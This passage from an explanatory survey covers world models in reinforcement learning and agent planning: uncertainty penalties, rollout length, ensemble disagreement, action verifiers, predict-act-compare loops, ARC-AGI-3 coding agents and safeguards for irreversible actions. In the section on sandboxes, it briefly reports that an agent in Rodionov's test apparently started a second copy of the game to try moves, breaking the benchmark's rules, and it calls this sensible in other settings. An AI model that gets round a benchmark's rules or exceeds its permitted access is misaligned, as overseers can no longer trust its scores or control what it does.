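| Tasks | λ = 0 | 0.04 | 0.2 | 1 | 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Walking and running (D4RL) | 80.1 | 79.8 | 80.4 | 73.1 | 57.4 |
| Walking and running, narrower data (NeoRL) | 64.7 | 61.5 | 59.8 | 58.3 | 42.5 |
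| Robot hand | 42.2 | 33.7 | 34.2 | 38.1 | 34.1 |
| Mazes | 43.2 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 12.0 |

On some datasets, a penalty helps much more than it does on average. On one set of hopping data, it raised the score from 54 to 106. NEUBAY scored 80.1 across the D4RL walking and running tasks, slightly below the 83.6 of the best method that builds in caution, and it was far behind on the full set of mazes, with 28.8 against 64.9. It did best with fairly varied recordings of moderately good behaviour, or with recordings of poor behaviour, where an agent gains little by staying close to the data.

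### Cutting rollouts short

An agent can also limit the damage from a bad model by stopping its use before errors build up. Janner and colleagues' method, MBPO, starts rollouts from states the agent has visited in the real environment and runs them for only a few steps. It replaces a few long rollouts from the beginning of a task with many short ones from all stages, so the agent can still learn about the end of a long task.

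In Janner and colleagues' first analysis, the guaranteed return was highest with rollouts of length zero, which means not using the model at all. They had assumed the worst case for how fast the model's error grows as the policy changes. When they measured this growth, they found that it was slower for models trained on more data. With a measured growth rate in the formula, short rollouts could do better than using no model, provided the error was low enough.

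Unlike MBPO, some methods use disagreement among the networks to decide when to stop a rollout. One is MOReL, from the same year as MOPO, which ends a rollout with a bad score once the networks disagree too much. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) builds on MBPO and adjusts the length of each rollout according to where the model seems reliable.

But stopping early causes its own problem. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned model in a leading penalty method with the simulator's true rules. Without model errors, the networks' predictions don't differ, so the penalty is zero. Many of the agents failed almost completely, though they should have done at least as well as before if model error had been the only problem.

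| Recorded data (moderately skilled runs) | Penalty method, learned model | Penalty method, true rules | RAVL, true rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Half-cheetah | 74.6 | 72.2 | 76.4 |
| Hopping robot | 106.6 | 17.2 | 101.6 |
| Two-legged walker | 87.7 | 7.2 | 101.2 |

Sims and colleagues trace the failure to the last step of each rollout. As in the skiing example, the agent learns a state's value from the value of the state that follows. It corrects its estimate for a state only when it acts from that state. Some states are so far from the recorded data that a rollout can reach them only on its last step. The agent uses its estimates for these *edge-of-reach* states but never corrects them. If an estimate is too high, the agent heads for that state, and the error spreads to its estimates for the states that lead there.

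In a small test environment with 10-step rollouts, correcting the values of 0.4% of the states the agent encountered fixed the problem. The benchmark runs support the same conclusion. The model would have had to predict rewards of around 100 million to explain the enormous values the agents had learned, but its predicted rewards stayed below 10.

Sims and colleagues propose a remedy, RAVL, which trains an ensemble of value estimates and uses the lowest one. It needs no penalty for model uncertainty. They think the older penalties worked on these benchmarks largely by accident, because networks also tend to disagree far from the recorded data, where the edge-of-reach states are. They accept that the learned models for these benchmarks are unusually accurate, and that elsewhere an agent may face both model errors and edge-of-reach states. Their argument doesn't explain the Doom agent that stopped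 its model's monsters from shooting, because that agent practised on whole episodes.

Ni and colleagues' results fit this account. A rollout's predicted return includes the estimated value of its last state, discounted for delay. With γ = 0.99, that estimate has a weight of 0.90 after 10 steps but less than 0.01 after 500. NEUBAY has no fixed limit on rollout length. It stops a rollout only when the disagreement is higher than anywhere in the recorded data, and its rollouts often last between 64 and 512 steps. When the researchers made rollouts stop sooner by lowering this threshold to the 90th percentile of the recorded data, the estimated values became far too high and the average score on the D4RL walking and running tasks fell from 80.1 to 22.5.

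Long rollouts still need a good model. NEUBAY rescales the activity inside each network to keep predictions from growing without limit. Reducing the ensemble from 100 networks to 5 lowered the same average to 65.9.

### Cautious in simulation, curious in reality

When an agent can still collect data, disagreement also shows it where to look. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *COPlanner*, use the same measure for both purposes. Whenever their agent needs an action, its policy proposes several. The planner simulates a few steps after each one and gives it the score

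score = total predicted reward + α × total disagreement

The agent then takes the action with the highest score. In simulated practice, α is negative, so the agent avoids situations where the model may be wrong. In the real environment, α is positive, so the agent seeks situations that are both promising and uncertain. Looking several steps ahead lets the agent avoid unreliable regions, whereas MOPO and similar methods measure the uncertainty of a simulated step only after generating it.

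Suppose the five networks predict an average of 11 minutes for the courtyard, with the same disagreement as before. With α = 1 on a real trip, the courtyard scores −9.4 and the corridor −9.8, so the robot tries the courtyard even though it looks slower. If the trip takes 8 minutes, the robot has corrected an error that a purely cautious planner would have kept.

Adding COPlanner to existing methods improved performance by 16.9% and 32.8% on two sets of control tasks with exact measurements, and by 9.6% on tasks where the agent worked from images. The agents also needed only about half as much real experience. This approach suits a robot when an occasional slow trip is acceptable, but not an agent that would have to delete a storage volume to learn what deletion does.

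*EpicWorldModel* (2026) uses a single model to look for uncertain situations. It samples several possible futures for the same action and measures how much they differ. These futures can also differ because of chance events, which exploration cannot make predictable.

### Training a model to avoid its own weak spots

*Plan To Predict* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) changes which next states the model predicts, whereas COPlanner changes which actions the agent simulates. In the paper's example, a simulated ant falls from the sky and lands at random on either side of a wall, and the model has little data about one side. An ordinary model predicts both landings, so many of its rollouts continue where it has little data. The *Plan To Predict* model learns to predict the landing on the side with more data more often.

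One approach treats prediction as a decision problem in which the policy stays fixed and the model makes the decisions. The state is the current situation and action, the decision is the predicted next situation, and the reward is the negative of the prediction error. This model minimizes the total error over several steps, whereas an ordinary model minimizes the error of each step separately.

The more successful of their two versions first trains the model in the usual way, then trains another network to estimate the size of the model's error. It generates rollouts by model-predictive control, choosing predicted states that keep the total estimated error low while the current policy supplies the actions.

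On a simulated hopping robot, this model was slightly less accurate than the alternatives for the first few steps, but its errors then grew much more slowly. Wu and colleagues also removed some of the data about one region of a maze. MOPO's rollouts kept entering that region, while theirs mostly avoided it, and their agent scored 230 to MOPO's 174.

The method can make the model misjudge how likely different outcomes are, which these tests don't measure. For example, the model might favour one side when the ant is equally likely to land on either. The penalty for error at the first step limits this bias but doesn't rule it out. A delivery robot trained this way might get too little practice with locked doors because it has few records of what happens after it finds one. The network that estimates the errors learns from the same records as the model, so it may miss the same things.

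### When every model makes the same mistake

Disagreement reveals an error only if the networks make different errors. It would not reveal the locked door in the first example. Suppose the robot trains each network on a random sample of its 20 trips through other doors. The networks' estimates of the chance that the door is open will average 0.95, with a standard deviation of about 0.05. That deviation is equivalent to about 0.7 minutes of travel time, while the real error is 9.75 minutes. If the networks agree about the corridor, λ would have to be almost 6 for the robot to choose it. A hundred more networks wouldn't help, because none of the trips was through this door.

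In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) tested whether this happens in a modern robot model. They used Push-T, a simulated task in which a disc pushes a T-shaped block, and trained three predictors that share one fixed, pretrained image network. Partway through each of 200 runs, they changed the environment, and they compared each run with an identical one without the change.

When the floor became slippery, so that the block kept sliding after a push, the error in its predicted position rose to 2.79 times its normal level, but disagreement fell to 0.77 times normal. An alarm that went off in 5% of ordinary runs went off in only 2% of the slippery-floor runs. A change in lighting, which didn't affect the block's motion, raised disagreement by 13%, more than any of the physical changes did.

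The researchers trace this to training, where the predictors learned to ignore how the block was already moving. In the training data, the block moves only while the disc is pushing it, so the latest image and the action are nearly enough to predict what comes next. On a slippery floor, the predictor also needs the block's earlier movement. When Khan and Šiljak hid that movement by replacing the two earlier images with copies of the latest one, the errors on the slippery floor changed by less than 3%, both for their own predictors and for the model's original release. A simple classifier could detect the slippery floor moderately well from the image descriptions, so the descriptions did contain some of the missing information. Starting the predictors from more varied weights would probably not help, because they would all still ignore the block's movement.

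Disagreement was more useful in familiar conditions. Its rank correlation with the real error was 0.56 one step ahead, so it was a fair guide to which predictions are difficult, but the correlation fell to 0.22 by the fifteenth step of a rollout. Khan and Šiljak also describe an audit by Vakalis of five similar predictors. Disagreement ranked their errors well when the actions came from a policy trained for the task (0.68). The result was inconclusive for random actions (0.03), which are closer to what a planner tries during a search.

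This result comes from one task and one type of model, and the three predictors had only about 5% of the original model's training. Khan and Šiljak don't conclude that MOPO or MOReL fail, since those methods work with exact measurements instead of images. Training on floors of varying slipperiness would probably fix this particular case, but a robot most needs a warning when it meets a change that its training data never included, and that could still happen.

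### Checking the state and the action separately

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Verifier*, start from the same objection. A model's own uncertainty is most reliable where the model is already accurate, and least reliable where the agent has hardly been. Their reply, published in April 2026, is to bring in evidence that the model didn't learn from. They split a prediction into two parts using Bayes' rule:

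P(s′ | s, a) ∝ P(s′ | s) × P(a | s, s′)

The first factor is whether the next state is *plausible* given the current one. A network can learn this from ordinary video, which is plentiful because nobody has to record the actions. The second is whether the action could have produced the change, which the researchers call *reachability*. An *inverse model* estimates this by inferring the action from the states before and after it. It can ignore most of the scene, since detecting that a robot arm moved left requires information about the arm but not about every object on the table.

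The method combines the two checks as follows.

1. A generator trained on video proposes several plausible future states.
2. The inverse model infers an action that would lead to each one.
3. The world model predicts the result of each action.
4. The program measures how far each prediction is from the proposed state.
5. The agent carries out the action with the largest mismatch, adds the result to its data and retrains both the world model and the inverse model.

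The world model comes last because it is usually the least reliable of the three. If it came first, it could produce impossible states that would cause errors in the inverse model too.

Liu and colleagues prove, for a simplified linear system, that inferring actions can be much easier than predicting states. Suppose a state consists of 20 numbers, 4 of which reveal the action, and an action consists of 2 numbers. Suppose both tasks are equally noisy and an error in the action causes an equal error in the state. With 50 recorded steps, the world model's average squared error is then at least 40 times the inverse model's, by their formula. The inverse model's advantage grows as the scene gets more complicated and shrinks somewhat with more data.

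They tested the method on three tasks in MiniGrid, a simple grid game, and on six simulated robot tasks. In MiniGrid, it improved the world model about as much as a method that was given the true errors in advance. On the robot tasks, they compared it with a method that chose the actions the world model was most uncertain about. The table gives the prediction error over 32 frames, with 200 training runs per task.

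| Task | Chosen by uncertainty | World Action Verifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Move a can | 22.9 | 18.2 |
| Lift a cube | 20.7 | 16.4 |
| Fit a square nut on a peg | 33.0 | 26.0 |
| Poke a cube | 25.2 | 22.4 |
| Pull a cube | 19.9 | 17.1 |
| Lift a peg | 19.4 | 16.8 |

The errors were 11% to 21% lower. When the inverse model had to use the whole scene, the improvement was smaller on every task. Liu and colleagues also report that their method needs about half as much data as the alternatives, and that policies trained with the improved models did about 22% better in settings with new objects. Each robot result comes from three training runs.

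In the lobby, this could expose the false belief about the door. If the generator had learned from security footage of people trying the door and turning back, it could propose a future in which the robot is still in the lobby. The inverse model could infer that the robot had tried the door. The world model would predict that trying the door gets the robot into the room. Because this prediction differs greatly from the proposed future, the robot would go and test the door. But if the footage showed only open doors, the generator probably wouldn't propose that future, and the false belief would remain. The slippery floor could be just as hard to detect, because an inverse model that focuses mainly on the robot may ignore how the block slides.

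A large mismatch can also come from an error in the generator or the inverse model, because the method, like the feasibility evaluators that reject unreachable targets, checks one learned model against others. The agent still has to carry out the action to learn which model was wrong. The method also needs three predictions, where a simpler one needs only one. Liu and colleagues used it to choose which data to collect, not to veto plans.

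## Checking predictions against outcomes while acting

Every action an agent takes tests its world model, because the result either matches the model's prediction or doesn't. The test is useful only if the agent keeps the prediction, compares it with the result and changes the model when the two disagree. Many agents skip at least one of these steps. The simplest form of model-predictive control, for example, observes the result of each action and plans again, but never compares that result with its last prediction.

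### The predict-act-compare procedure

1. Before acting, the agent records the result it expects, in a form that an observation could contradict. "The door will open" can turn out false, but "the delivery will make progress" is too vague to test.
2. It carries out the action.
3. It observes the result.
4. It compares the observation with the recorded prediction.
5. If they match closely enough, it goes on to the next action in the plan.
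6. If they don't, it stops, drops the rest of the plan and records the failure. It repairs the model so that the model no longer makes the false prediction, then plans again from the state it observed.

Step 5 requires deciding which differences matter. *Generating Optimal Plans in Highly-Dynamic Domains* (2012) gives the example of a game in which a ball keeps moving while the agent plans. If the ball rolls closer, the old plan still works and the agent should ignore the change. An agent that restarted after every small difference might never finish planning.

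The game-playing agent in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (2021) plans again if its own position isn't as predicted, or if it is within about three squares of a dangerous object whose position isn't as predicted. Surprises elsewhere on the screen don't interrupt it. At the start of a new game, when its predictions would nearly all be wrong, it stands still for 15 steps and watches what moves.

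### Replanning without repair

Suppose the delivery robot finds the door locked, goes round by the corridor and arrives after 20 minutes. It has corrected its belief about the current state, and its new plan was sensible. But if P̂ still gives the door a 0.95 chance of being open, the robot will head for the same door on the next delivery. It will keep averaging 15.5 minutes a trip, even though it replans correctly whenever it finds the door locked.

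Adding each result to the count corrects the false prediction, but slowly. The robot pools all doors, so its estimate starts at 19 out of 20, and it would take nine locked doors in a row to bring the estimate below two thirds, where the corridor looks better. Those results would also lower its estimate for every other door in the building. A separate count for this door would correct the prediction faster without changing the estimates for other doors.

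*Online Adaptation of Sampling-Based Motion Planning with Inaccurate Models* (2024) describes the same problem in robots that already have an estimate of where their model is inaccurate. If a robot hits something on the route it thought best and replans with the same estimate, it gets a similar route. Replanning can fail even when every action succeeds. According to *Online Replanning in Belief Space for Partially Observable Task and Motion Problems* (2019), a robot that has to drive to an object, move its arm and pick the object up may never pick it up if it replans from scratch after each action. Each new plan has to preserve some of the earlier progress.

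An agent can also avoid a false prediction without correcting it. In *Planning and Execution using Inaccurate Models with Provable Guarantees* (Vemula, Oza and colleagues, 2020), a robot arm had to carry a dumbbell past a box, using a model that treated the dumbbell as light. The planned route went over the box, but partway up the motors reached their limit and the arm stopped rising.

The CMAX method compares the predicted and observed states after every action. If they differ, it leaves the model unchanged and raises the cost of that action in that state to the total number of states. An ordinary step has a cost of at most 1, so the planner will try almost any other route first. The robot moved the dumbbell behind the box in 36 steps, whereas it moved a light wooden block over the top in 26.

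Vemula and colleagues prove that the robot reaches its goal within

(number of states) × (number of wrong predictions + 1)

steps. With 100 states and 3 wrong predictions, that is 400 steps. The proof assumes that actions have no random effects, that the planner can search every state before each step, that its first estimates of the remaining cost are never too high, and that some route to the goal always avoids the actions already known to go wrong.

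Avoidance worked well when there was little time to learn. In a simulated task, a gripper had to push a cube around obstacles that were missing from the model. CMAX succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts, and a planner whose model included the obstacles succeeded in 17. Two methods that learned corrections to the model succeeded in only 3 and 10. Vemula and colleagues attribute this to the number of real actions needed to learn the corrections.

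Correcting the model worked better than CMAX in a grid world where the robot slid two squares on ice instead of moving one. With ice on 80% of the squares, a planner that corrected its model took 2,185 steps on average, while CMAX took 2,869. CMAX also penalizes wrongly predicted moves that help the robot, such as a slide that carries it two squares closer to its goal.

### When it pays to look first

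The delivery robot doesn't have to try the door to find out whether it is open. Suppose that for 1 minute it can look down the hall and see whether the caretaker has locked it, then take the corridor if so. If p is the probability that the door is open, looking first takes an average of

1 + 5p + 10(1 − p) = 11 − 5p minutes

The corridor takes 10 minutes and trying the door takes 20 − 15p minutes, so looking is the best choice when p is between 0.2 and 0.9.

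| Believed chance that the door is open | Corridor | Try the door | Look first | Robot's choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 10 | 18.5 | 10.5 | Corridor |
| 0.30 | 10 | 15.5 | 9.5 | Look |
| 0.50 | 10 | 12.5 | 8.5 | Look |
| 0.95 | 10 | 5.75 | 6.25 | Door |

With the true probability of 0.3, looking is the best choice and takes 9.5 minutes. But the robot decides whether to look using the same estimate that looking would test. Because its estimate is 0.95, it expects looking to waste half a minute, so it doesn't look and loses an average of 6 minutes.

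This robot discovers that the door is locked when it gets there, but a robot that is wrongly pessimistic about the door may never discover its mistake. If it gives the door a 0.1 chance of being open, it always takes the corridor and never tries the door, so the predict-act-compare procedure can't correct its estimate.

An agent whose predictions keep coming true may not discover that its model is wrong. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook demonstrates this with the shortcut maze, which the course handout *Worksheet 9* (2019) reprints. For 3,000 steps, the agent can reach the goal only by going around one end of a barrier. Then a gap opens at the other end, creating a shorter path, and the old path stays open. Dyna-Q, a version of Sutton's Dyna, has already learned that this end is blocked. It plans with that model and keeps taking the long path, which still works as predicted, so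 it doesn't find the shortcut. In a companion maze, the path the agent has been using closes after 1,000 steps. The agent walks into the barrier and soon has evidence that its model is wrong.

A variant called Dyna-Q+ does find the shortcut. It keeps track of how long ago it last tried each action in each state, and when it practises in its model, it replaces the predicted reward r with

r + κ√τ

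where τ is the number of steps since the last real try and κ is a small constant. The bonus keeps growing until the agent goes back to check. Because the agent plans with the bonus, it can also work out a long series of moves to reach something it hasn't tried for a while.

A similar bonus would help the pessimistic robot. Suppose κ is 0.1 minutes and τ counts trips. The robot expects looking to take half a minute longer than the corridor, so it looks once the bonus exceeds 0.5, after just over 25 trips. To try the door without looking, it would need a bonus of 8.5, which takes more than 7,000 trips. The bonus therefore leads the robot to try quick tests before slow ones. If the pessimistic belief is true, the looks add about 0.02 minutes per trip on average. But the bonus depends only on time, so it is the same for checking a lock as for testing whether the robot can survive a staircase.

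### Stopping at the first mismatch

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The player has to work out what each action does and how to win, and the score depends on how many actions it uses compared with humans. Too much trial and error in the game lowers the score, so an agent benefits from a model in which it can experiment without using actions.

In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, Rodionov (2026) has a language model agent write its world model as a Python program. The agent starts with empty templates for predicting the next screen and for planning, which contain nothing specific to any game. Rodionov instructs it to replay the recorded actions whenever it changes the program and check that the program reproduces what happened. To carry out a plan, the agent uses a tool that runs each action in both the program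 and the real game, compares the resulting screens, and stops at the first difference. The agent can bypass this tool, but it is instructed to fix any mismatch before continuing.

A program can pass the replay test by treating each awkward observation as a special case. When a wall blocks a move, for example, the program might use the rule "the player can't move right from this square" instead of "the player can't walk through walls", which explains the same failed move and also predicts what will happen at other walls. Rodionov's system therefore repeatedly prompts the agent to replace special cases with simpler, more general rules.

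With GPT-5.5, the agent solved 15 of the 25 public games and had an average score of 58.12%. With GPT-5.4, it solved 8 and scored 41.29%. The benchmark's creators had reported scores below 1% for leading models in March 2026.

Rodionov ran the agent once on each game with each model, and the results were uneven. In one game, the GPT-5.5 agent took 1,586 actions without completing any of the six levels, while the GPT-5.4 agent completed four. Rodionov suggests that the agent sometimes settles on a wrong model too early and keeps refining it instead of considering alternatives. Stopping at a mismatch doesn't prevent this, because the agent can patch the program just enough to explain the latest failure. He proposes having the agent choose actions that could prove its model wrong, or keep several competing models. He didn't measure how much the checks contributed, and he mentions preliminary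 signs that simpler versions may do about as well.

### Treating failures as counterexamples

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) presents a system for the same games that does look for evidence against its own model. It also writes its model as a Python program and replays past observations. Alongside the program, it keeps notes in ordinary language on ideas it can't yet settle, and counts of what each action has done to each type of object.

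When the program predicts that a series of actions will win, the agent carries them out and checks each step against the prediction. If the plan works, the agent has completed the level. If a prediction fails, the agent drops the rest of the plan and has found a counterexample to the program on the route to its goal, where an error matters most. Courtis and colleagues call this "goal-directed falsification". The system may collect a few more failures before it rewrites the program, since several related failures can make the error easier to identify. It then revises the program until it reproduces every recorded step. In some rounds, a separate critic looks for rules that fit only the layout of one level.

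This can't reveal something that no plan ever touches, so the system also uses its counts to choose experiments. Suppose the agent has pressed "right" ten times and the player has moved six times. These games have no random events, so the mixed result means that the model is missing something. If the system separates the cases with a wall on the right from those without, the player always moves in one group and never in the other. The system scores its uncertainty about a group as

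1 − (number of times the most common result occurred) / (number of tries + 1)

By this formula, the ten mixed tries score 0.45, while the separated groups score 0.14 and 0.20. A consistent group's score keeps falling with more tries, so the agent uses its actions elsewhere. The delivery robot's records for this door would be similarly mixed, but finding what distinguishes the locked days might require information it doesn't record, such as the caretaker's shifts.

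| System | Language model | Average score | Games completed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPINE-World | GPT-5.5 | 84.3% | 21 of 25 |
| OPINE-World | Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.4% | 20 of 25 |
| OPINE-World without the counts | Claude Opus 4.8 | 58.2% | 12 of 25 |
| Rodionov's system, as Courtis and colleagues report it | GPT-5.5 | 63.7% | 14 of 25 |

On their own, GPT-5.5 scored 0.5% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%. The version without the counts still stopped at mismatches and repaired its program, so the 20-point drop is evidence that waiting for predictions to fail isn't enough.

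Courtis and colleagues looked more closely at nine games where the two versions completed different numbers of levels. The version without the counts had explored too little. It had correctly modelled 96% of the effects it had seen, but it had seen only 449 different effects, compared with 920 for the full system. In one game it completed none of the seven levels, while the full system completed all of them.

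### Acting only on confirmed facts

An agent can also refuse to commit to a plan until it has checked the facts the plan depends on. *Active Epistemic Control for Query-Efficient Verified Planning* (Qu, 2026) describes an agent that keeps separate lists of facts it has observed, such as "the microwave is closed", and predictions. Repeating a prediction never moves it to the list of facts, and the agent bases each new prediction only on the facts, so one guess doesn't become evidence for the next. This prevents the error in which a language-model agent writes "the folder now exists" and later relies on its own sentence.

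The agent starts with several candidate plans and a list of what each requires. For each requirement it hasn't settled, a model estimates the probability that the requirement holds and how uncertain that estimate is. If the probability is close to one half or the uncertainty is high, the agent checks whether the requirement holds. Otherwise, it accepts the prediction for now and discards any plans that conflict with it. It commits to the best remaining plan only if every requirement is an observed fact or follows from observed facts.

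In the lobby, the robot could use its 0.95 estimate that the door is open to discard plans that need it to be locked, but it would have to confirm that the door was open before setting off through it. If the estimate is right, this rule adds half a minute per trip. If the true probability is 0.3, it saves 6 minutes. Checking every time therefore saves time overall if more than about one in 13 beliefs held this confidently is that wrong.

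Once the published algorithm has accepted a prediction, it doesn't go back to confirm it. Unless the agent happens to observe the predicted fact while checking something else, or can infer it, a plan that depends on the prediction fails the final check and the agent has to start another round of planning.

Qu proves that the chance that a committed plan will work is at least

1 − (the sum of the error probabilities of the facts the agent looked up)

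If the agent looks up five facts and has a 1% chance of misreading each, its plan will work at least 95% of the time. Prediction errors don't affect this bound, because they can make the agent discard a good plan but can't make it accept a bad one. The proof assumes that the agent's initial observations are right and that the final check never passes a bad plan when the facts are right.

The second assumption is hard to meet, because the check needs an accurate description of what each action requires and what it does. In Qu's experiments, a language model wrote the lists of requirements. If the list for deleting a storage volume doesn't include "no live service uses this volume", the agent will never check whether one does. The method therefore protects much better against false beliefs about the current state than against false beliefs about what actions do.

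The method succeeded 98.7% of the time on 134 household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation, compared with 98.3% for WALL-E 2.0, an agent that learns rules from its failures. The difference is about half a task. On ScienceWorld, the method scored 61.4 on familiar kinds of task and 58.6 on unfamiliar ones, compared with 60.1 and 54.8 for the next best method.

Removing parts of the system gives better evidence about the checks. Without the final check, the failure rate on the household tasks rose from 2% to 9%, and the agent replanned twice as often. Without the rule for deciding when to look, the failure rate was 4%. But the system also learned from failed attempts, succeeding on 88% of the tasks in the first round and reaching about 98% only after three or four rounds of corrections. Its high success rate therefore depended on these corrections as well as on confirming facts.

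### Planning with checked and unchecked predictions

In *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026) tested whether a bad world model is better than none. Their agent managed a simulated software team for 12 steps. Rushing out features added technical debt, and high debt caused bugs. The final score was features shipped, minus bugs, minus half the debt.

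| How the agent chose its actions | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Planning three steps ahead with a verified program | 7.5 |
| Planning three steps ahead with the true rules | 7.5 |
| A simple rule, with no world model | 5.0 |
| Random actions, average of five runs | 3.8 |
| Planning two steps ahead with a language model's predictions | 0.0 |

The program matched the true rules, so it led to the same score. The agent that planned with a language model's guesses did worse than one that acted at random. Schwoebel and colleagues note that when their software couldn't parse the language model's reply as a valid state, it assumed that the action had changed nothing. The score of 0.0 therefore reflects both false predictions and badly formatted ones, and they didn't record how many there were of each. They think that planning with an unverified model is worse than not planning, whatever the mix. That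 is true of the system they built, but if most replies were unreadable, the result would be weak evidence of how well language models predict. The language model was also small, with 7 billion parameters, and the agent could plan only two steps ahead because each prediction was slow.

"Verified" has a narrower meaning here than elsewhere in this subject. The language model that made the step-by-step predictions also wrote the program, using the same written description of the rules. The researchers accepted the program if it ran without errors and never broke certain conditions, such as a limit on the values a number could take, with an optional review by a second model. A program could pass these checks and still have the rules wrong. When a weaker model wrote the programs, all of them passed, but none was correct in every case. The successful program did match the true rules on separate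 tests, but a company that only had a description of its own business would have no true rules to compare with.

### What matching the past leaves open

A model can reproduce every recorded observation and still be wrong about what the agent does next. Schwoebel and colleagues tested a program that memorized 10,000 random steps in the software team simulation and made predictions by finding the most similar one. It predicted all eight of its 20-step test runs perfectly, but got 30% right on a set of questions that covered every rule, including rare situations.

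They also asked three language models to work out the rules from recorded steps alone. The resulting programs answered between 33% and 43% of the questions correctly, and the largest model did worst. When a language model was given the written rules, its program answered every question correctly. The recorded steps came from random actions, which rarely built up much debt, so they contained little information about how debt causes bugs. For example, a rule of one bug for every 4 units of debt makes the same predictions as a rule of one for every 8, as long as debt stays below 4.

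Choosing the actions helped more than using a larger model. In another experiment, the agent had a list of 108 possible sets of rules and eliminated any that made a false prediction. When it chose the actions that best separated the remaining possibilities, and deliberately built up debt, it found the right set after 11.2 steps on average. With random actions it took 14.7 steps, and in two out of five cases it didn't find the set within the limit. The agent could succeed only because the true rules were on its list. Courtis and colleagues also acknowledge that their replay test doesn't guarantee anything about situations the agent hasn't visited.

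### Actions that cannot be undone

The predict-act-compare procedure detects a false prediction only after the agent has acted on it, which is too late if the action can't be undone, such as deleting the only copy of a database. The mathematical guarantees have the same limitation. CMAX's guarantee holds only if a route to the goal remains open after every mistake, and *Online Replanning in Belief Space* guarantees eventual success only in certain settings, such as those without dead ends.

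Observing an environment can change it irreversibly. Qu notes that an agent may have to open a container to see what is inside, which changes the state it was trying to observe. The system therefore records everything the agent sees after a check, including any changes the check caused.

An agent can often test part of a dangerous action without carrying it out. Some commands have a *dry run* mode that shows what they would do. For example, `git clean -n` lists the files that `git clean` would delete. The list can expose a false belief about what the command does. It is less likely to expose a false belief about whether anybody needs the files, because it may look exactly as the agent expected.

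An agent can try an action and see its effects in a *sandbox*, a separate copy of the system where mistakes do no harm. Rodionov found that in an early test, one agent appeared to have started a second copy of the game, where it could try out moves without using up its real ones. This broke the benchmark's rules, but it would have been a sensible precaution with a company's data. A sandbox result applies to the original only if the two are alike in the ways that affect the outcome. A copy of a database contains the same records, but no customers rely on it, so deleting it won't show who would be harmed by losing the original. The sandbox must also be separate from the real system, which PocketOS's test environment turned out not to be.

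The agent can also start with a reversible step. Before deleting a storage volume, it could disconnect the volume for an hour and see whether anything stops working. If live bookings fail, the agent reconnects the volume, and the company has had a short interruption instead of losing its data. An hour without failures doesn't prove that the volume is unused, since a program that needs it might run only once a month.

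When an agent has to apply the same action to many items, it can try one first. Moving a single file and checking that it has arrived would expose a missing destination folder before the agent puts the other files at risk. One trial is enough if the fault affects every file. If the fault affects one file in 100 at random, the agent would need to check about 300 files to have a 95% chance of seeing it, and by then it would probably have damaged about three. The agent should therefore keep a copy of each file until it has checked that the file moved correctly.

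Some actions have no reversible first step that tests the agent's prediction. An agent can send an email to itself to check the formatting, but it can't find out how a customer will react without sending it to the customer.

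## Deciding whether a prediction is reliable enough to act on

An agent that can't test an action first, such as emailing a customer, has to decide whether the evidence it already has is good enough. Knowing its model's overall accuracy may not help, because a plan can depend on the few predictions that are wrong. Several recent methods instead check whether the evidence shows that one particular plan is better than another. The most fully developed is Dual-Frontier, which Zhu and colleagues published in September 2026.

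### One model, two decisions

Suppose a robot has three grippers, A, B and C, which pick up a parcel 25%, 24% and 75% of the time. Its model predicts the correct rates for A and C, but 26% for B. If the robot now uses A, it can safely rely on the model when deciding to switch to C. But the model also predicts a higher rate for B than for A, and switching to B would make the robot slightly worse at picking up parcels.

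Zhu and colleagues use a similar example to show that evidence which justifies one decision may not justify another, even with the same model and task. A large error can also be harmless, as when the model always gets the parcel's colour wrong but no decision depends on it.

Whether an error matters therefore depends on the advantage at stake. Dual-Frontier compares a *reference* policy, such as what the agent does now, with a *candidate* policy that the model favours.

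### Why failures don't show what to fix

When a plan turns out badly, engineers want to know whether to improve the planner or the model. Let J* be the best return any available policy could achieve, π̂ the policy the planner chose using its learned model, and π° the policy the same planner would have chosen using the true transition law. Then:

lost return = [J* − J(π°)] + [J(π°) − J(π̂)]

The part in the first brackets is the planner's share of the loss, and the rest is the model's. Suppose the delivery robot could also reach the room through the basement in 8 minutes, but its planner never evaluates that route. With a correct model, the robot would take the corridor in 10 minutes, so the planner accounts for 2 minutes of the loss. The robot actually tries the door, which takes 15.5 minutes on average, so the model accounts for the other 5.5. The model's share can be negative, because a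 false prediction sometimes leads a limited planner to a better choice.

Zhu and colleagues prove that watching an agent act may reveal nothing about how its loss divides between the model and the planner. Their proof amounts to an example in which a robot earns 1 point for opening a storeroom and has a red, a blue and a green key. Red never works and green always does, but the planner compares only red and blue, and picks red if they look equal. The model predicts that no key works, so the robot always tries red, fails and loses the point it could have earned with green.

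| How often the blue key works | Points with a correct model | Planner's share of the loss | Model's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Never | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The robot's record is the same in every row, so an engineer who has the planner's code, the model and an unlimited number of recorded failures still can't tell which row is true. Any estimate of the planner's share could be wrong by half a point or more, and the safest estimate is half a point. Checking the model's predictions about the red key against the record doesn't help either, because they are all correct.

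Trying the blue key can reveal the cause of the loss. In a test with 400 pairs of small simulated worlds that differed only in an action the agent had never taken, the researchers' method identified the cause 50.25% of the time without targeted trials of that action, and every time with enough of them. The theorem shows only that a record can be uninformative. If the robot's predictions had often failed, the engineer would at least know that the model was wrong, though not how much return was lost as a result.

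### The acceptance rule

Dual-Frontier doesn't try to assign blame. It accepts the candidate only if

predicted advantage − model error − estimation error > 0

The predicted advantage is how much more return the candidate gets than the reference in simulated rollouts. The estimation error allows for the limited number of rollouts, and the model error allows for the difference between the simulation and reality. Both errors are also amounts of return.

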